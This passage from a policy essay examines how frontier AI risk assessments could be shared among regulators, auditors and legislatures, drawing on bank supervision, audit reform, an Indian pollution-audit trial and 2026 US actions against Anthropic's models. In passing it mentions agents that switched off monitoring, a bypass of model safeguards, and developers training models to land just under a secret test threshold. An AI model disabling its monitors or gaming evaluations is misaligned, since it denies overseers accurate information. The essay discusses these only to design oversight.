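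A law can avoid this by giving one body the duty to respond and the power to act alone. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would be the only federal official who could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it clear whom to blame for inaction, but if the Secretary ignored a warning, no other federal official could step in on those grounds.

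Other recipients could make such inaction harder to hide. The law could require the lead agency to answer each serious finding in writing within 30 days and send a copy to the audit office. If the agency missed the deadline, the audit office could tell the legislature without revealing the weakness. The auditor and the audit office would check that the agency had responded, but the agency would still decide what to do.

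More recipients also mean more opportunities for a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that each body holding a secret has a 2 per cent chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year would be nearly 10 per cent with five holders, and about 64 per cent if all 50 state attorneys general held it.

The calculation is a good argument against sending everyone the full file, but a much weaker one against dividing it. In the hypothetical case, dozens of bodies could know that agents had switched off monitoring, while only the auditor and the regulator's technical staff knew how the agents had done it. The auditor and those staff could read that part on the company's premises, so no outside body would need to keep a copy. The state attorneys general could receive the finding and the repair deadline, and ask a court for the rest if they needed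 it for a case.

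## Who can bend the recipient: companies and governments

Dividing a risk assessment among several bodies does little good if each interprets its part the way a developer or a president would like. Measures that reduce companies' influence over these bodies can also increase political control by governments, and funding is the simplest example. An agency funded by developers' fees doesn't have to please the politicians who set budgets, but it has a reason to please the developers. A publicly funded agency has the opposite problem.

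### How companies gain influence

Most of a company's influence over its regulator comes from ordinary parts of supervision, and the usual remedies have costs.

| Channel | How a company gains influence | Usual remedy | What the remedy can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees | The regulator or auditor fears losing the income | Public money | Politicians can cut the budget |
| Hiring | Staff hope for a better-paid job at the company | A waiting period before they may take one | Fewer specialists apply |
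| Expertise | Staff rely on the company to explain its own evidence | In-house specialists who run their own tests | A bigger budget, which politicians usually control |
| Repeated dealings | Staff come to trust people they meet every week | Moving staff between companies | Lost knowledge, and a way to move an awkward critic |

Research on capture in AI policy so far consists mostly of arguments and interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials work on. Thirteen named advocacy, and nine named companies' management of information. The interviews can show what informed people worry about, but not how often capture happens.

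*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is especially prone to regulatory capture: the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Policymakers who know they lack expertise look for experts, many of whom work for the companies. Risk assessments make this worse, because an official who has trouble understanding a long assessment will probably ask the company that wrote it to explain.

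*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the risk of capture as a reason not to have a central AI regulator, and notes that AI companies wouldn't be the only ones trying to influence it. Lawyers, healthcare companies, universities and the media stand to lose business to AI, and they might press a regulator to read assessments too harshly. A recipient that resists pressure from developers therefore isn't necessarily neutral.

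### A regulator that lived on bank fees

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was a US federal agency that supervised savings banks from 1989 to 2011 and relied on fees from them for its funding. According to InvestmentNews' *Chummy OTS blew it on WaMu*, a Senate investigation found that one of them, Washington Mutual, provided 12 to 15 per cent of the agency's budget. Senator Carl Levin, who led the investigation, called this a "clear conflict of interest".

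The agency's examiners repeatedly found significant problems in the bank's lending, property appraisals and risk management between 2004 and 2008, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. Washington Mutual promised to correct them and didn't. The OTS took no enforcement action until the bank was losing billions of dollars. The agency also resisted, and at times impeded, examinations by the FDIC, which insured the bank's deposits. Washington Mutual, which had about $300 billion in assets, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in US history.

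The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that bank examiners were demoralised because they couldn't stop unsafe practices, and that supervisors treated banks as constituents. More expertise would not have solved this. An AI office could likewise hire excellent evaluators and then overrule them.

The investigators found that the OTS depended on Washington Mutual and was lenient with it, but this doesn't prove that the fees caused the leniency. The agency's leaders also believed in light regulation. In 2003 its director posed for photographers with a chainsaw beside a stack of banking rules. The FDIC's income came from banks too, yet it wanted tougher supervision of Washington Mutual.

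Two differences between the agencies may explain this. The FDIC's insurance fund would have to pay depositors if the bank failed, so leniency could be expensive. And banks could leave the OTS by changing the kind of licence they held, taking their fees with them. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the OTS from another federal regulator in 2007. Fees seem most dangerous when the company that pays them can switch regulators. When Congress abolished the OTS, it gave most of the agency's work to another regulator funded by bank fees, but it left large savings banks with fewer regulators to choose from.

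### Company auditing before and after 2002

American company auditors have long had a similar conflict of interest, because the companies they check pay them. In 2000 Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other services, much of it consulting. Rejecting Enron's accounts would have put both fees at risk. Until 2002, the profession also largely supervised itself, and the big firms reviewed each other's work. Deloitte, another large firm, reviewed Andersen's auditing practice and gave it a favourable report within weeks of Enron's bankruptcy.

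The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 left companies paying their auditors, but it banned those auditors from also selling them most consulting services and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can fine them. The board is funded mainly by a mandatory fee on thousands of listed companies, so no audit firm can threaten its budget.

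There is some evidence that inspection works. Several countries refused to let the board's inspectors in, and Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) used this to compare foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States. Auditors the board could inspect were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in a client's financial controls. The countries differed in other ways, but the comparison is fairly convincing because the auditors hadn't chosen whether to be open to inspection.

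The board's inspectors found serious gaps in the evidence behind 46 per cent of the audits they examined in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. They pick risky audits, so the figures overstate how common bad audits are. But the findings suggest that the inspectors were still willing to criticise the firms after two decades of dealing with them.

The board was more vulnerable through hiring. Between 2015 and 2017, the audit firm KPMG recruited people from the board and obtained confidential lists of the KPMG audits that inspectors planned to examine. One leaker still worked at the board and hoped for a job at KPMG. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. If an AI regulator's evaluator told a developer which tests were coming, the developer could prepare the model for them.

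Congress also tried to protect the board from politics by allowing the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which appointed its members, to dismiss them only for good cause. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down that protection because it left the president with too little control over people who exercise executive power. The SEC dismissed the board's chair in 2021, a few months after a new president took office. In 2025, after another change of president, the next chair resigned at the SEC chairman's request. An AI board built on this model might resist pressure from developers quite well but have little protection from a determined White House.

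### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should pay an auditor comes from factories in western India. In the state of Gujarat, many polluting plants must hire an outside auditor to measure their emissions each year and report to the state's pollution regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year trial involving 473 plants. About half of them, which the researchers picked at random, had their audits under new rules:

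1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could no longer choose.
2. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technical staff returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Their auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the repeat measurements put the true figure at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, which let a plant pass without reporting suspiciously low pollution.

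Under the new rules, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Duflo and colleagues also found that plants then cut their emissions by about a fifth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much plants differ from each other. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity, so once it had accurate figures, the owners of the dirtiest plants had good reason to cut emissions.

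Some auditors worked under both sets of rules in the same year, and they were more truthful at the plants where the pool paid them, so the old system had not simply attracted dishonest people. But every plant in the trial group got the whole package, so the results can't show how much a central pool would achieve without the repeat measurements, which may have mattered just as much.

### Offices and auditors that depend on a few developers

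An AI regulator funded by fees could depend on its largest payers even more than the OTS did. If ten developers shared an office's costs equally, each would provide 10 per cent of its budget; if five did, each would provide 20 per cent, a larger share than Washington Mutual provided to the OTS. New York's new office, which will charge large developers for its costs, has some protection because they can't take their fees to another New York regulator. But they can still ask Congress for a weaker federal law that overrides New York's.

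The audits Illinois will require are closer to Gujarat's old system, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. A state could copy Gujarat's new system by having developers pay into a fund, choosing each auditor at random from an approved list, and having a second team repeat some of the tests on a stored copy of the model. Auditors whose results the second team couldn't reproduce would lose pay or their place on the list.

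This would work better for some parts of an assessment than for others. A second team could check whether a model really failed a set of hacking exercises. But no test can measure whether the remaining risk of a catastrophe is "very low", so an auditor who wanted to please a developer could report every test result honestly and still be generous in the conclusion. Accuracy bonuses might even encourage auditors to focus on results that others can repeat.

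A shortage of auditors would also weaken the lottery. If only four firms were qualified, each developer would draw any given firm about once every four years, and an auditor who had offended a developer could expect to be assigned to it again. The auditor's staff might want jobs at the developer too. A longer list would help, but the state would have to keep out firms that don't understand the models.

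Someone also has to run the fund, and if a minister could choose the auditor, the government could send a harsh one to a company it disliked and a lenient one to a company it favoured. Choosing auditors by lottery prevents both this and developers shopping around for a lenient auditor, provided that officials can't quietly change the list. It is also one of the few remedies for capture that doesn't give the government more discretion.

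### A threshold set by the National Security Agency

Events in Washington in 2026 show how much discretion a government can already use. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing officials to design a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use this process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

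Officials would also design a voluntary framework for those models. A developer could let the government examine a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help the government choose those partners. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement, and WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* noted that developers would still control release dates. But Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that developers can decline the program but not the designation, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

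An earlier draft allowed 90 days. Trump rejected it hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Breaking Defense reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, led the opposition to the longer period. He welcomed the change because developers could take part without delaying their releases. Companies also wanted a shorter period, although that alone doesn't show that they caused the change.

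The NSA would be hard for a developer to capture because it doesn't depend on industry fees and has its own experts in cyberattacks. However, it works for the president and keeps most of what it knows secret, so the public would have little chance of noticing if the White House pressured it.

### The framework that nobody published

The order required only the testing process to be classified. Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. Semafor reported plans to brief companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and noted that companies outside the briefing could struggle to decide whether to take part.

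Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, pointed out that the big companies had read the rules, while open-source developers had largely missed the preview. A small developer can't adapt to a rule it hasn't seen, or complain that officials are applying it unevenly, so political control can help the companies that a government is supposed to supervise.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) argued that the text appeared to be unclassified, since officials had shown it to private companies. It also said that California's legislators were about to vote on AI standards without having seen the federal rules. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses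 to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents.

### The testing centre that stopped publishing

The Commerce Department already had a unit that tested frontier models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI had voluntary agreements with developers and published some of its findings, including serious security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented the new order.

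Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter on 30 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible, because outside researchers and businesses used its work (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). His objection is evidence that the dispute didn't simply follow party lines.

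The pause was still in place in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes a unit with a new name, no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices.

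Defenders of the change told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. That may be true, since nobody had paid it much attention before. But informal reporting leaves few records, so a later investigator might be unable to find out who asked for a finding to be softened. A centre this small, with no permanent director to protect its staff, would also find it hard to refuse such a request.

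### Nineteen days without Anthropic's strongest models

The most forceful federal action began on Friday 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order. The Commerce Department barred Anthropic from letting any foreign national use two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Protect Democracy's court filing, the company had ninety minutes to comply. It couldn't separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it shut off both models for everyone.

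Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites reports that another US company had warned senior officials about a way around the models' safeguards. The workaround could have let users find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), citing Axios, adds an official's claim that the government had earlier asked Anthropic to pause the release and that the company had declined.

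Anthropic gave a different account of the danger in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It wrote that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that a demonstration it reviewed had uncovered a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had a commercial reason to play down the problem, and without the government's evidence outsiders couldn't tell which side was right.

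The legal basis was unusual too. Mayer Brown explains that the Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that letting someone use software over the internet doesn't count as exporting it. The department had often restricted particular buyers or countries, but it had never restricted every foreigner's access to an AI model. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers.

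On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and four days later it withdrew the controls. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department had re-evaluated the risk of the models being diverted to the wrong users. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Bove's (2026) *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

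Some observers suspected retaliation. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, published by Just Security, notes that the Department of War had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out its models in June. Semafor reported in June that the White House had also asked OpenAI to limit its next model to approved users and that OpenAI had agreed, which is some evidence against this theory. Anthropic may have received an order because it had turned down a request. The government could have settled much of the argument by publishing its reasons.

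The episode could also make developers' risk assessments less candid. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said openly that someone would probably find a general way around the model's safeguards eventually. If a narrow bypass can take a company's best product offline within hours, its lawyers may want the next assessment to disclose less, especially if it goes to the Commerce Department and the company can't predict how the government will use it.

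### The government's security reasons

The government had real reasons for concern. Anthropic had limited early access to Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities. Despite its doubts about the law, Mayer Brown thought public evidence supported the government's fear of foreign military intelligence services using the models. If officials believed attackers could get past the safeguards that weekend, they could not reasonably have waited for a public hearing.

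Keeping the threshold secret also makes some sense. A company that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold, much as Gujarat's auditors reported emissions just below the limit. A foreign government could learn from a published test which attacks American officials fear most. For similar reasons, the administration might have wanted to review what CAISI published until it had decided which findings to classify.

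These reasons don't cover everything the government withheld. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that officials should review dangerous models before release, but points to decades of export rules on encryption and computer hardware. Those rules gave companies public thresholds while the government kept its assessment methods classified. The government could likewise say which kinds of ability lead to a review, how long a review can last and how a developer can appeal.

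About 100 organisations had early access to restricted models when De Mooy wrote in August, and the government had published no criteria for choosing them. The criteria would be quite useful to a company that wanted access and of little use to an attacker. Keeping them secret mostly protects officials' freedom to choose, which also makes favouritism possible.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework, because it is voluntary, leaves security gaps if a major developer declines to join. The government might then never examine the companies that most need checking.

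### Which recipients resist which pressure

No recipient can completely resist pressure from both companies and governments. The ratings below are rough, because a recipient's funding and the rules for dismissing its leaders can matter as much as what kind of body it is.

| Recipient | Resistance to companies | Resistance to the government of the day |
|---|---|---|
| Agency on public money | Fairly good if it has its own specialists | Poor, since its political superiors can direct it |
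| Agency on developers' fees | Poor if a few companies pay most of the bill | Better protected against budget cuts but not against orders |
| Board with fixed terms | Fairly good if members have no ties to developers | Good only if the government can't easily dismiss them |
| Auditor whom the developer chooses | Poor | Fairly good, unless the government can threaten its licence |
| Auditor drawn by lot and paid from a pool | Fairly good for results that others can check | Fairly good while nobody tampers with the list |
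| The public | Good, but the developer usually writes what it reads | Good once the assessment is out |
| Legislature | Mixed, since companies can fund campaigns | Good only if the opposition also gets the information |
| Audit office | Good, since developers don't pay it | Fairly good, though officials can delay its access to records |

An audit office resists pressure from both companies and governments well, partly because it has little contact with the industry. If it began examining developers' own files, its staff would meet the companies more often and might get job offers from them. Long fixed terms protect the heads of the British and American offices, but not the specialists who would read the files.

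Publication and an auditor drawn by lot have roughly opposite strengths. The auditor can catch a misleading report, but a confidentiality agreement may stop it from telling anyone when officials ignore the problem. The two therefore work better together, particularly if the auditor must publish a verdict on a date that no minister can change.

Resistance to pressure matters most when the company and the government want the same thing. Critics of the changes at CAISI fear that the White House could soften CAISI's findings to please the technology industry, which would be both capture and political control. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) similarly criticizes the administration's openness to outside interests. In that situation, moving the assessment to another federal department would achieve little. A recipient outside the administration's control,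 such as a state attorney general, an opposition legislator or a foreign regulator, would have more reason to speak up.

Foreign regulators have their own weakness, because Washington can cut off their access to American models overnight. The June order covered every foreign person, so as written it would have stopped European and British officials from testing Fable 5 or Mythos 5. White reported that Dirk Gotink, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, told Anthropic at the July hearing that the transatlantic partnership might not be "as solid as we always expected". Even if it cuts off access, Washington can't easily take back a written assessment that a regulator already holds.

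## What secrecy protects and what it costs

A regulator's copy of a risk assessment is one more copy that somebody could steal. Developers and governments often cite this risk to justify keeping the whole document secret, but an assessment usually mixes passages that could help an attacker with others that would only embarrass the company.

### Four kinds of sensitive content

| Content | Example | Harm from publishing it | When the harm fades |
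|---|---|---|---|
| Details that help an attacker | The points at which a model corrected a tester's plan for growing a pathogen | Someone could follow the corrected plan without the model | Perhaps never |
| Weaknesses in safeguards | A way of phrasing requests that gets past a filter | Someone could get dangerous help or steal the model | After the repair, unless other developers have the same weakness |
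| Trade secrets | How the company produces its training data | A rival could copy the method | When rivals catch up |
| Embarrassing facts | Staff left a filter off for months | The company could lose customers or face stricter rules | Outsiders face no harm to begin with |

Only the first three give a reason for secrecy, and those reasons can stop applying. While Anthropic's bioweapons filters were off for its contractors, publishing that fact could have alerted a malicious contractor to the gap. Once the company had switched the filters back on, publishing it would mostly have embarrassed the company.

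Protecting trade secrets is a weaker reason for secrecy than it may seem. Goldstein and Sapra (2012), in *Should Banks' Stress Test Results be Disclosed?*, point out that when a company loses money because a secret leaks, its competitors usually gain, so the loss to society may be small or zero. This argument is weaker for AI, where a leaked training method could help a careless developer build a more dangerous model. But protecting trade secrets is still a poor reason to withhold anything from a regulator, which doesn't compete with the company.

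US bank regulators began to separate out their most dangerous files in July 2026. The examples in Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of 'highly sensitive' exam materials* (2026) include files a criminal could use, such as network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which authorized hackers try to break into a bank's systems. The regulators rely on the bank's managers to identify these files, but examiners can still read them all. If an AI developer sorts its own assessment and the public gets only what is left, a self-serving label does more damage, because the public can't read what was withheld.

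Companies' one serious argument for keeping embarrassing facts secret is that they will be less honest with a regulator that publishes what they admit. American bank supervision has relied on this argument for decades.

### How bank supervisors keep their findings secret

Federal examiners inspect every US bank at least once a year, or every 18 months for some small ones. They rate each bank's capital, quality of loans and other assets, management, earnings, access to cash and exposure to market changes. Each rating runs from one, the best, to five. The Philadelphia Fed's *Should Regulators Reveal Information About Banks?* (2014) notes that only the bank's top management receives the ratings.

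Regulators classify the examination report as confidential supervisory information, along with letters between examiners and the bank and the examiners' internal notes. The US freedom-of-information law exempts this material from disclosure, and the bank generally can't publish its own report without permission. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, argues in *Bank Supervision* (2026) that this secrecy is necessary for the "candid information exchange" on which supervision depends.

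The OCC nevertheless proposed loosening its rules in August 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor's *OCC Proposes Sweeping Reforms to Confidential Supervisory Information and FOIA Disclosure Rules* (2026) explains that banks could share reports with possible merger partners, incoming senior executives and some government bodies without asking the OCC first, if they followed set safeguards. The OCC found that its current rules often interfere with ordinary business. So the agency, which defends secrecy as the basis of candour, is willing to let many more people read the reports, but not the general public.

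Two details of the proposal would be useful in an AI law. Records that a bank creates for its own business generally wouldn't become confidential just because the bank had shared them with the OCC. Without a similar rule, an AI developer might claim that it could no longer publish a test result after sending it to a regulator. The OCC would also normally release its records after 25 years unless it had good cause to withhold them. An AI law could also set an expiry date for confidentiality, though after a much shorter period.

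### Prescott's model of candour

*Should Bank Supervisors Disclose Information About Their Banks?* (Prescott, 2008) puts the candour argument in mathematical form, and *The Costs and Benefits of Bank Supervisory Disclosure* (Prescott and Slivinski, 2009) explains it in words. Examiners can't see everything inside a bank, so they depend partly on what it tells them. A bank that admits a problem has to deal with the supervisor. If the supervisor publishes the result, the bank also has to deal with investors, so it may say nothing. A healthy bank has little to hide, so the supervisor loses information mainly about the weak banks, which it most needs to understand.

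Suppose a bank has bad loans and fixing the problem would cost $10 million (the numbers here are invented). If the bank hides the loans, examiners have a one-in-four chance of finding them, in which case the bank would have to fix the problem and pay a $50 million penalty. If the regulator publishes its findings, a bank with known bad loans also pays $30 million more to borrow from worried investors.

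| The bank's choice | Cost if findings stay secret | Cost if the regulator publishes |
|---|---|---|
| Admit the problem | $10 million | $40 million |
| Hide it and get caught | $60 million | $90 million |
| Hide it, on average | $15 million | $22.5 million |
| Cheaper choice | Admit it | Hide it |

In this example, secrecy makes the bank honest only if the penalty is between $30 million and $120 million. Below that range, hiding the loans would be cheaper even if the findings stayed secret. Above it, admitting the problem would be cheaper even if the regulator published it. With the original $50 million penalty, honesty would also be cheaper despite publication if examiners had more than about a 45 per cent chance of finding the loans.

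Prescott also argues that regulators must stop banks from publishing their own ratings. If publication were voluntary, the banks with the highest ratings would publish them, and investors would suspect every bank that stayed silent. The better of the silent banks would then publish too, until only the weakest had anything to gain from silence. An AI regulator that gave developers confidential ratings would face the same problem as soon as one developer advertised a good rating.

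### What the argument assumes about penalties

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (2024), by the financial economists Hamid Mehran and Chester Spatt, points out that Prescott's model already needs penalties, because banks have reasons to mislead supervisors even in private. It also says Prescott leaves out the benefits of letting investors put pressure on a badly run bank. Where those benefits exist, Mehran and Spatt would publish more and raise the penalties for lying.

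California's SB 53 keeps secret the summaries that developers submit about risks from internal use of their models. But its penalties are small for a large developer, and Cal OES can't demand the evidence that might expose a misleading summary, so the secrecy probably does little to make developers more candid. The EU can impose far larger fines for misleading answers, so it could probably publish more of what developers tell it without making them less candid, if it has a decent chance of catching lies.

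In *Disclosure of Stress Test Results*, Berlin (2015) found another drawback of secrecy. Even if a regulator hides its findings, investors can often see its orders, such as an order to raise more capital. A risky bank will therefore not admit that it is risky unless the regulator sometimes chooses not to issue the order. Berlin expresses this condition as p_l ≥ (1 − m) × p_h, where p_l is the chance that a bank that admits being risky avoids the order, p_h is the same chance for a bank that says it is safe, and m is the chance that the regulator discovers the truth about a bank that says it is safe.

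Suppose banks that say they are safe always avoid the order unless the regulator catches them lying (p_h = 1). If the regulator has a one-in-four chance of catching a lie, it can get honest answers only by letting at least 75 per cent of the banks that admit they are risky avoid the order, so it can seldom act on what it learns. Berlin concludes that publishing is more likely to be better when the regulator's own risk measurements are inaccurate. Tests of frontier AI are still fairly unreliable, which is a reason to doubt that an AI regulator would gain much from secrecy.

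Berlin and Prescott's two critics, Mehran and Spatt, draw different conclusions about heavy penalties. In Berlin's model, a regulator that could punish lies very harshly should always choose secrecy, because it could then easily obtain honest reports. But the model's regulator always tries to do what is best for society, so outsiders have no bad decisions to catch. Mehran and Spatt trust regulators much less. They say examiners delay lowering a bank's rating because they fear being wrong, and that a bank's political contacts can cause further delays.

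Mehran and Spatt cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose supervisors struggled for more than 18 months before it failed in 2023. The public learned of the bank's condition only when it collapsed. They concede that publishing the supervisors' assessments probably wouldn't have saved the bank because the assessments were inadequate, which weakens the example. Publication might still have shown people earlier that the supervisors were doing poorly.

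### What happened when regulators published stress tests

US regulators have published some of their judgements about banks since 2009. That spring they tested whether the 19 largest banks could survive a deeper recession, and published each bank's results. Ten banks had to raise a total of about $75 billion. Prescott and Slivinski supported publishing these results because the test was meant to reassure investors, which secret results could hardly do. The Federal Reserve released less detail in 2011, but a 2010 law soon required yearly tests and public summaries.

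Investors learned something new from the results. Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the New York Fed found in 2010 that investors had mostly guessed which banks would fall short, but not by how much. Banks with an unexpectedly large shortfall lost value when the results came out. Mark Flannery, Beverly Hirtle and Anna Kovner found in 2017 that share prices and trading volumes also moved unusually strongly after later results, especially for riskier banks.

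Goldstein and Sapra feared that investors might overreact to the results, or do less research of their own once regulators published theirs. Flannery and colleagues found no sign of less research. Goldstein and Sapra favoured publication overall, partly because it would hold regulators to account. They suggested publishing totals for the whole industry to limit the side effects, but this approach would work less well for the handful of frontier AI developers.

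The tests also changed how banks lent. Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found in 2018 that tested banks lent less, particularly to riskier borrowers. Kristle Cortés and colleagues found in 2020 that the banks most affected by the tests lent less to small businesses. These changes may make banks safer, though some sound businesses probably lost loans. The studies don't isolate the effect of publishing the results, because a poor result could also limit a bank's payments to shareholders.

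Publishing a test can encourage companies to game it. Chicago Booth's *Bank Stress Tests* warns that banks might rearrange their balance sheets to pass, at the expense of their long-term value. In a theoretical model by Dogra and Rhee (2017), banks may all move towards whatever portfolio does well in the test, which would leave them exposed to the same shock. AI developers could likewise adjust their safeguards to the same public test and all miss the same risks. A regulator can reduce this problem by publishing results but not the exact questions, as the Federal Reserve did for years by keeping much of its testing model secret.

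Stress tests are only indirect evidence about candour. Regulators run them largely on data that banks must submit in a fixed format, while banks' conversations with examiners have stayed secret. The tests show that investors can cope with bad news about particular banks, but they don't show that bankers would speak as freely if regulators published the examinations too. Leaked ratings add a little evidence. In 2024 the press reported that 11 of 22 large banks had a middling rating for operational risk and governance, and Mehran and Spatt say no bank run followed.

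The case for keeping embarrassing facts secret is stronger in banking than in AI. A bank can fail because its depositors learn that it might, but a model doesn't become more dangerous because the public learns that its developer made a mistake. Investors may also react mildly, as they did to the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus. A developer may have more to fear from the government, whose June order took Anthropic's best models offline. Keeping an assessment from the public doesn't protect the developer from officials who have read it.

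### Two intrusions into government files

Secrecy also fails if the recipient can't protect the file. In January 2024 an intruder had access for four days to the Chemical Security Assessment Tool, an online system in which US chemical plants recorded how they protected themselves from terrorists. The system belonged to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the government agency that advises other organizations on computer security. CISA (2024) wrote to the plants that the intruder might have seen their site security plans and assessments of their own weaknesses. SC Media's *CISA hack exposed data of chemical facilities* adds that the files listed the plants' addresses and the dangerous chemicals they held.

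CISA had encrypted the data and found no evidence that the intruder copied any of it. But Cybersecurity Dive reported that the agency couldn't rule out theft and had notified organisations representing more than 100,000 people. The press reported the intrusion in March, while CISA's notification letter is dated 20 June, according to The Record's *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities*. A plant whose security plan had leaked in January could have relied on it for nearly five months before that letter.

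The programme that collected the files had also expired in July 2023, according to CPO Magazine's *CISA Warns Chemical Facilities of Data Theft*. CISA was still storing records of the plants' weaknesses online six months after losing the authority to run the programme. An AI agency could avoid this by deleting the most dangerous details once it no longer needs them, but the developer would have to keep its own copy for later investigations.

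The second breach lasted much longer. Fortune (2025) reported that hackers had access to roughly 150,000 OCC emails from May 2023 until the agency removed the intruders in February 2025. They got into the mailboxes of senior officials and of supervisors of international banks. The OCC (2025) told bank chief executives in a letter that the intruder had used an account with administrator privileges. According to S&P Global, Microsoft alerted the OCC to the suspicious activity.

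On 8 April, the OCC (2025) declared a major incident involving access to its emails. PYMNTS's *OCC Notifies Congress of 'Major Security Incident' Involving Email Access* quotes the OCC's admission that the emails included "highly sensitive information" about banks' financial condition. They may also have contained details of banks' cybersecurity weaknesses, according to PYMNTS's *OCC Hack Prompts Information Sharing Limits From Big Banks*. If so, the OCC had kept secrets that could help an attacker in the same email system as its ordinary correspondence.

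The breach also made banks less willing to share information. Bloomberg Law's *JPMorgan, BNY Limit Information Sharing With OCC After Hack* (2025) reported that both banks had stopped sending information to the agency electronically. They could still use paper or flash drives, which are slower. Prescott's argument concerns what a regulator chooses to publish, but a breach can discourage candour too. For AI developers, a legal duty of confidentiality such as Article 78 of the EU's AI Act protects files only as well as the recipient secures its computers.

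In July 2026 the three main federal bank regulators announced that examiners would review highly sensitive files on site or in other ways that avoid copying them onto government systems (FDIC, 2026). They also promised to tell a bank about any serious breach within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevented this. BPI, a lobby group for large banks, said the new procedures reduced risk "without compromising supervisory effectiveness".

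On-site reading has drawbacks that BPI didn't mention. If the agency has no copy, an audit office may be unable to check what examiners saw. Examiners also have a harder time comparing companies when each one's files stay in its own building. An AI regulator could reduce the first problem by requiring the developer to preserve the exact file and by keeping a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text.

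### The chemical reading rooms

A 1999 compromise over information about possible chemical accidents falls between secrecy and full publication. US law requires thousands of plants to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan for preventing accidents. Part of the plan, the off-site consequence analysis, estimates how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach in the worst case and how many people live within that distance. Neighbours have good reason to read it, but a terrorist could use a national collection of these estimates to find the deadliest target.

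The first risk management plans were due in June 1999. Officials worried about the worst-case scenarios going online, and in August Congress passed the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which required the government to write rules on public access. According to FindLaw's *Don't Forget Public Meeting For Risk Management Plans*, the Act also required plants that had submitted a plan to hold a public meeting by February 2000, where neighbours could ask questions.

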